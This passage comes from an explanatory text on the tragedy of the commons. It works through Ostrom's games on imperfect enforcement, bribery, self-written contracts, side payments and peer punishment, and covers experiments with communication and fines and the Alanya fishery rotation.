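The probability of a fine must therefore be more than 50 percentage points higher for heavy users than for light users. If the authority judges both kinds of herder correctly with the same probability p, it fines heavy users with probability y = p and light users with probability x = 1 − p. The condition becomes 2(2p − 1) > 1, so p must be above 0.75.

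Ostrom's fourth game sets p at 0.7. In the table below, the first three rows are Ostrom's, and the last uses the same formula with an accuracy of 80%:

| Rule | Both light | Only heavy user | Only light user | Both heavy | Equilibrium payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | 10 | 11 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine of 2, always correct | 10 | 9 | −1 | −2 | 10 |
| Fine of 2, correct 70% of the time | 9.4 | 9.6 | −1.6 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
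| Fine of 2, correct 80% of the time | 9.6 | 9.4 | −1.4 | −1.6 | 9.6 |

At 70% accuracy, both herders still overgraze and pay an average of 1.4 each in fines, so they are worse off than they would be without regulation.

The accuracy threshold of 0.75 depends on the size of the fine. A fine of F is large enough when (2p − 1)F > 1, where p is the accuracy of enforcement, so at 70% accuracy any fine above 2.5 works. With a fine of 3, both herders hold back and average 9.1 each, after losing an average of 0.9 to wrongful fines. No fine works at 50% accuracy, because light users are then fined as often as heavy users.

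On the herders' table, a fine of 20 is twice the temptation, as in Ostrom's games, so the accuracy threshold is again 75%. With 70% accuracy, both herders overgraze, and each keeps an average of 30 − 14 = 16 after fines. A fine of 30 would restore restraint and leave each with an average of 50 − 9 = 41. An authority that makes mistakes may therefore need a harsher fine, which herders who show restraint will sometimes pay by mistake.

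The authority collects the fines and could spend them on the village, so they are not lost to society as a whole. But Ostrom points out that these games leave out the cost of running the authority. She also believed that such mistakes by the authority were more common than policy writers assumed, though the games cannot show how common they are.

Enforcement can also fail because of the enforcers. Ostrom describes how governments nationalised forests that villages had owned and regulated for generations, and cites studies of the disastrous results in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India. Some national agencies issued elaborate rules but could not employ enough foresters to enforce them. They also paid their foresters so little that many took bribes. In effect, nationalisation removed the villages' limits on access and opened the forests to everyone.

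If herders can bribe the guard, the bribe replaces the fine as the penalty for heavy use. Suppose the fine is 15, but a guard who catches a heavy user will accept 7.5 to ignore it. A herder still gains 2.5 from heavy use after paying the bribe, so both overgraze even if the guard catches them every time. The fine deters them only if the guard demands a bribe above 10.

### A contract that the herders write themselves

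In Ostrom's fifth game, the herders negotiate before putting any animals on the meadow. They agree on how many each may graze and hire someone to enforce the agreement, at a cost of e to each of them. The enforcer acts only on terms that both have accepted. If they agree, each gets 10 − e. If they don't, they play the first game and each gets 0. Both therefore gain from a contract if e is below 10. With the payoffs in the herders' table, each could pay up to 20 for enforcement without being worse off.

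Paying for enforcement can itself be a dilemma, as Faysse points out about the cost of setting up rules. Suppose enforcement on the herders' pasture costs 24 in total and binds both herders no matter who pays. If they share the cost, each gets 38. If only one pays, that herder gets 26 and the other gets 50. If neither pays, each gets 30. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither pays. Ostrom's contract avoids the problem by requiring both herders to agree, so neither can benefit from a contract that only the other pays for. If both sign, each gets 38, but if either refuses, there is no contract and each gets 30.

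Faysse describes an experiment by James Walker and colleagues in which players proposed ways to divide a shared resource and then voted on them. Voting greatly improved the results, and a unanimity rule worked better than majority rule.

A herder who would get 30 without a contract does better to accept a final offer of 35, even if the other herder would get more, so the payoffs alone don't support Ostrom's assumption that either herder would veto a contract with unequal terms. The cost of enforcement can still be divided too unequally for both to sign. A herder who had to pay all 24 would get only 26 and would refuse. *The Allocation of Interests and The Maximization of Each Player's Benenfits* (Xiang, Luo and Yang, 2025) similarly concludes that parties who jointly supervise food safety must share the costs equally if they share the benefits equally.

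Ostrom argued that herders who use the same meadow every year know how many animals it can feed and can see what their neighbours do. They also have a reason to report each other's violations. A government agency has to hire monitors and make sure they do their work. But the herders can also misjudge the meadow's capacity, their monitoring can break down, and the enforcer may fail to act.

The herders write the rules in this game, so it is a good answer to the claim that an authority must impose them. But it does not show that the herders can do without an enforcer, because Ostrom follows game theory in treating a contract as binding only if an external actor enforces it without fail. That actor need not be a government. Businesses often hire private arbitrators, and sports leagues employ their own monitors.

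### Dividing the pasture

Other writers have called private property the only solution. If a fence kept each herd on its own half, a heavy user would gain 40 but bear all 60 of the damage. Each herder would then get 50 from light use and 30 from heavy use, whatever the neighbour did. Fencing would be worthwhile if it cost each herder less than 20, including the cost of keeping the neighbour's animals out.

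This calculation assumes that both halves produce grass every year. Ostrom points out that rain may fall on one part of a pasture this year and another part next year. Suppose all the grass, worth 100, grows on one half each year, and nobody can predict which. Herders who share the pasture and hold back get 50 each. With a fence, one gets 100 and the other gets nothing. The average is the same, but a herd may not survive a year without grass. The herders could sell each other fodder or insure each other, but sharing the pasture spreads the risk without their having to set up a market.

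Fish and flowing water are harder to divide than land. A person can own the right to catch a certain amount, use certain equipment or fish at a certain time, but the stock usually remains common, so someone must still check catches or equipment. Divided land also needs enforcement, because the authority must protect the boundary even though it no longer needs to count each herder's animals.

### Paying for restraint

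Herder 2 gives up 10 by grazing lightly and Herder 1 gains 30, so a payment between 10 and 30 for that restraint leaves both better off. For example, each herder could offer the other 15 to graze lightly. A herder whose neighbor grazes lightly then gets 50 by doing the same and 60 − 15 = 45 by grazing heavily. If the neighbor grazes heavily, the herder gets 20 + 15 = 35 by grazing lightly and 30 by grazing heavily. Restraint is therefore dominant, and when both herders hold back, the payments cancel out.

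The offers must be binding. Once Herder 2 has grazed lightly, Herder 1 would gain 15 by refusing to pay. If Herder 2 expects that, the offer has no effect. A court could enforce the payment, but it would need to know how Herder 2 had grazed.

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) analyses a game in which both players first make binding offers of payments that depend on what either of them does. The offers cost nothing to make, and both players know all the payoffs. The two may still fail to reach the highest total payoff, because each makes the offers that serve his or her own interest.

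The yield-model pasture with payoffs of 20, 18, 16 and 15 is one of these cases. Its payoffs are 16 higher than those in an example by Jackson and Wilkie in which two people can contribute to a public good. Suppose only Herder 1 can make offers, and promises to pay Herder 2 just over 1 for restraint. Herder 1 then grazes heavily. Herder 2 grazes lightly, because light use now brings just over 16 and heavy use brings 16. Herder 1 ends up with almost 19, which is more than the 18 from mutual restraint.

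Herder 2 could do the same to Herder 1. Jackson and Wilkie prove that an outcome can occur in equilibrium only if each player gets at least as much as they could by being the only one to make offers. Here, each herder would need at least 19, or 38 in total, but mutual restraint yields only 36. So no equilibrium exists in which the herders make definite offers and then both hold back.

On the herders' table, the same tactic gains nothing. Herder 1 would have to pay 10 for Herder 2's restraint and would end up with 60 − 10 = 50, the same as from mutual restraint. Jackson and Wilkie find that binding offers can support mutual restraint in a game with this structure. The method fails when T − R is larger than P − S, because a user then gains more by overgrazing beside a light user than they must pay for that user's restraint. On the herders' table, both differences are 10, so the method only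 just works. If T were 61, a herder could get almost 51 by paying for the other's restraint while overgrazing.

A third person can solve this problem. Each herder could leave a deposit with a villager who has no animals, and forfeit it to the villager by grazing heavily. If the penalty were owed to the other herder instead, that herder could cancel it by promising to pay it back. Cancelling a penalty owed to the villager would be expensive, because the other herder would have to cover it with his own money. Jackson and Wilkie show that with such a bystander, mutual restraint can be an equilibrium whenever both players prefer it to an equilibrium of the original game.

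The order of the offers may also matter. Jackson and Wilkie thought it made little difference to their main result, but *Alternate contracts for side payments*, a later paper on two-player games, found that one type of efficient outcome is possible more often when the players make offers in turn.

A different kind of contract shares income. If the herders always split the total equally, each gets 50 when both hold back, 40 when only one does and 30 when neither does, so light use is dominant. They need not share everything. If they pool a share s of their earnings and divide the pool equally, heavy use changes the user's own payoff by

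10 − 20s,

so pooling more than half is enough. Some Japanese fisheries share income, which Faysse reports also encourages fishers to share technical knowledge. Sharing has the drawback that Lloyd described, since partners who divide the proceeds have less reason to work. In an overfished sea, however, some reduction in effort is what the partners need.

### Why punishment by the players is also a dilemma

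The herders might try to enforce restraint themselves. Suppose each sees how the other has grazed and can then give up 5 to make the other lose 15. If both were certain to punish heavy use, light use would be the dominant choice. Beside a light user, a herder would get 50 from light use and 45 from heavy use. Beside a heavy user, a herder would get 15 from light use and 10 from heavy use, after giving up 5 to punish the other.

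But in a one-shot game, a self-interested herder will not spend 5 to punish the other for overgrazing, because punishment cannot bring the grass back or affect any later choice. Both herders can predict this, so both overgraze. The threat to punish becomes credible only if punishing brings the punisher some benefit, such as better behaviour in future years or satisfaction from seeing a cheat suffer.

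With more herders, a second difficulty is that each would prefer somebody else to pay for punishment, even if it would protect the pasture. Faysse calls a system of sanctions a public good for this reason, and notes that theory predicts people will provide too little of it. In many experiments, however, players are willing to pay for punishment.

### Experiments with talk and fines

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are only words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested this idea in *Covenants with and without a Sword* by letting groups talk, fine each other or do both. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) gives the details and results of this series of experiments.

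Eight people played together for many rounds. In each round, each player divided 10 or 25 tokens between a private activity with a fixed return and a shared resource whose return fell as the group used it more. The group would earn the most by putting a total of 36 tokens into the resource. In equilibrium, each player would put in 8, or 64 in total, and the group would earn 39% of the best possible yield. Some groups could talk face to face, but the experimenters did not enforce their agreements, and each player then chose anonymously.

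In other groups, players could see how many tokens each numbered participant had put in, and could pay a fee to fine one of them. Groups with 25 tokens per player had these average results:

| Rules | Net yield, as a share of the best possible | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk or fines | 21% | |
| One chance to talk | 55% | |
| Talk before every round | 73% | |
| Fines without talk | 37% | 9% |
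| One chance to talk, with imposed fines | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then a vote in favour of fines | 93% | 90% |

Players fined each other, mostly the heaviest users, contrary to the prediction for purely self-interested people. But when they could not talk to each other, they imposed so many fines that the group ended up worse off than with none. The experimenters deducted the fines from players' earnings, whereas a real village might keep the money and spend it on something useful.

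Groups that talked before every round, without any fines, had a better final result than groups that talked once and had fines imposed on them. The groups that voted for fines did best, and their members broke agreements only 4% of the time. But the experimenters let these groups choose whether to have fines, so the ones that voted for them may have been more cooperative to begin with.

Talk also worked better when players could do less damage. If they had only 10 tokens each, groups that talked repeatedly got 99% of the best yield, compared with 34% for groups that could not talk. With 25 tokens each, players were more tempted to cheat and broke agreements more often.

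Talk seems to do more than help people find the best plan. In an experiment by Robert Moir that Ostrom describes, the experimenter told players which joint strategy would earn the most. This affected their choices only in the next round. In conversation, people can also make agreements, learn whether others keep them and criticise those who don't.

Marco Janssen, Robert Holahan, Allen Lee and Ostrom later ran an experiment with a more realistic resource. More than 400 students took part, according to *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), an Arizona State University account. Each student moved a figure around a screen to collect tokens, which grew back unless the group took them too fast. The game ended if the tokens ran out. Some groups could use a chat room, some could impose costly fines, and some could do both.

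Students who could not communicate overharvested. Those who could talk did much better, and the improvement lasted after the chat room closed. Costly fines did not improve the harvest. Lee said cooperation broke down only when one or two members ignored the rules the group had made.

Neither set of experiments tests the one-shot game between two herders, because the groups were larger and their members could respond to what others had done earlier. Members who cheated could expect criticism or retaliation, even though nobody outside the group enforced its agreements. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that groups like these need an outside enforcer. They also suggest that fines work best when people have first agreed what the fines are for.

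Faysse also describes an experiment by Juan-Camilo Cardenas and Ostrom in which face-to-face discussion between rounds led to more cooperation than random audits by an outside regulator. Audits may still work, because their effect depends on how often they catch people and on the size of the fine.

### The fishery at Alanya

*Beyond markets and states*, Ostrom's Nobel lecture, says that large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world challenge the assumption that governments always manage resources better than their users do. One of the best-known cases of users making their own rules is the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, which Ostrom describes from research by Fikret Berkes. About 100 fishers worked there, many in boats with crews of two or three. In the early 1970s they competed for the best fishing spots, sometimes violently, and the competition raised their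 costs.

Members of the local cooperative experimented for more than a decade before settling on a rotation. Every September, the fishers list all licensed fishers and all usable fishing sites, which are far enough apart that nets at one do not block fish from reaching the next. They then draw lots for their starting sites. Each boat moves one site east every day until January, then one site west every day until May, so every boat gets a turn at the best sites.

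The rotation takes almost no extra effort to police, since the fishers would be at their sites anyway. A fisher whose turn it is at a good site will almost certainly be there early and will notice anyone else who tries to use it. The other fishers support that fisher's right to the site, because they will want the same support when their own turn comes. They have settled the few violations at the local coffeehouse.

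But the payoffs are probably closer to those in Chicken than to those in the herders' table. Suppose a good site is worth 10 to a fisher who has it alone and a poor one is worth 6, but two boats that fight over the good site get only 4 each. A fisher who expects to find someone at the good site does better at the poor one. The rotation tells each fisher where the others will be, much as a mediator's recommendations do in Chicken. Following it is then in each fisher's own interest, which would not be true with the herders' payoffs.

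The fishers rely partly on the state. National law gives cooperatives authority over local arrangements, and each year the fishers deposit the signed list of sites with the mayor and the local police. The rotation controls where each boat fishes but doesn't limit how much it catches. If fishers could gain by setting extra nets at their own sites and taking fish that would otherwise reach their neighbours, they would need another rule to prevent it.
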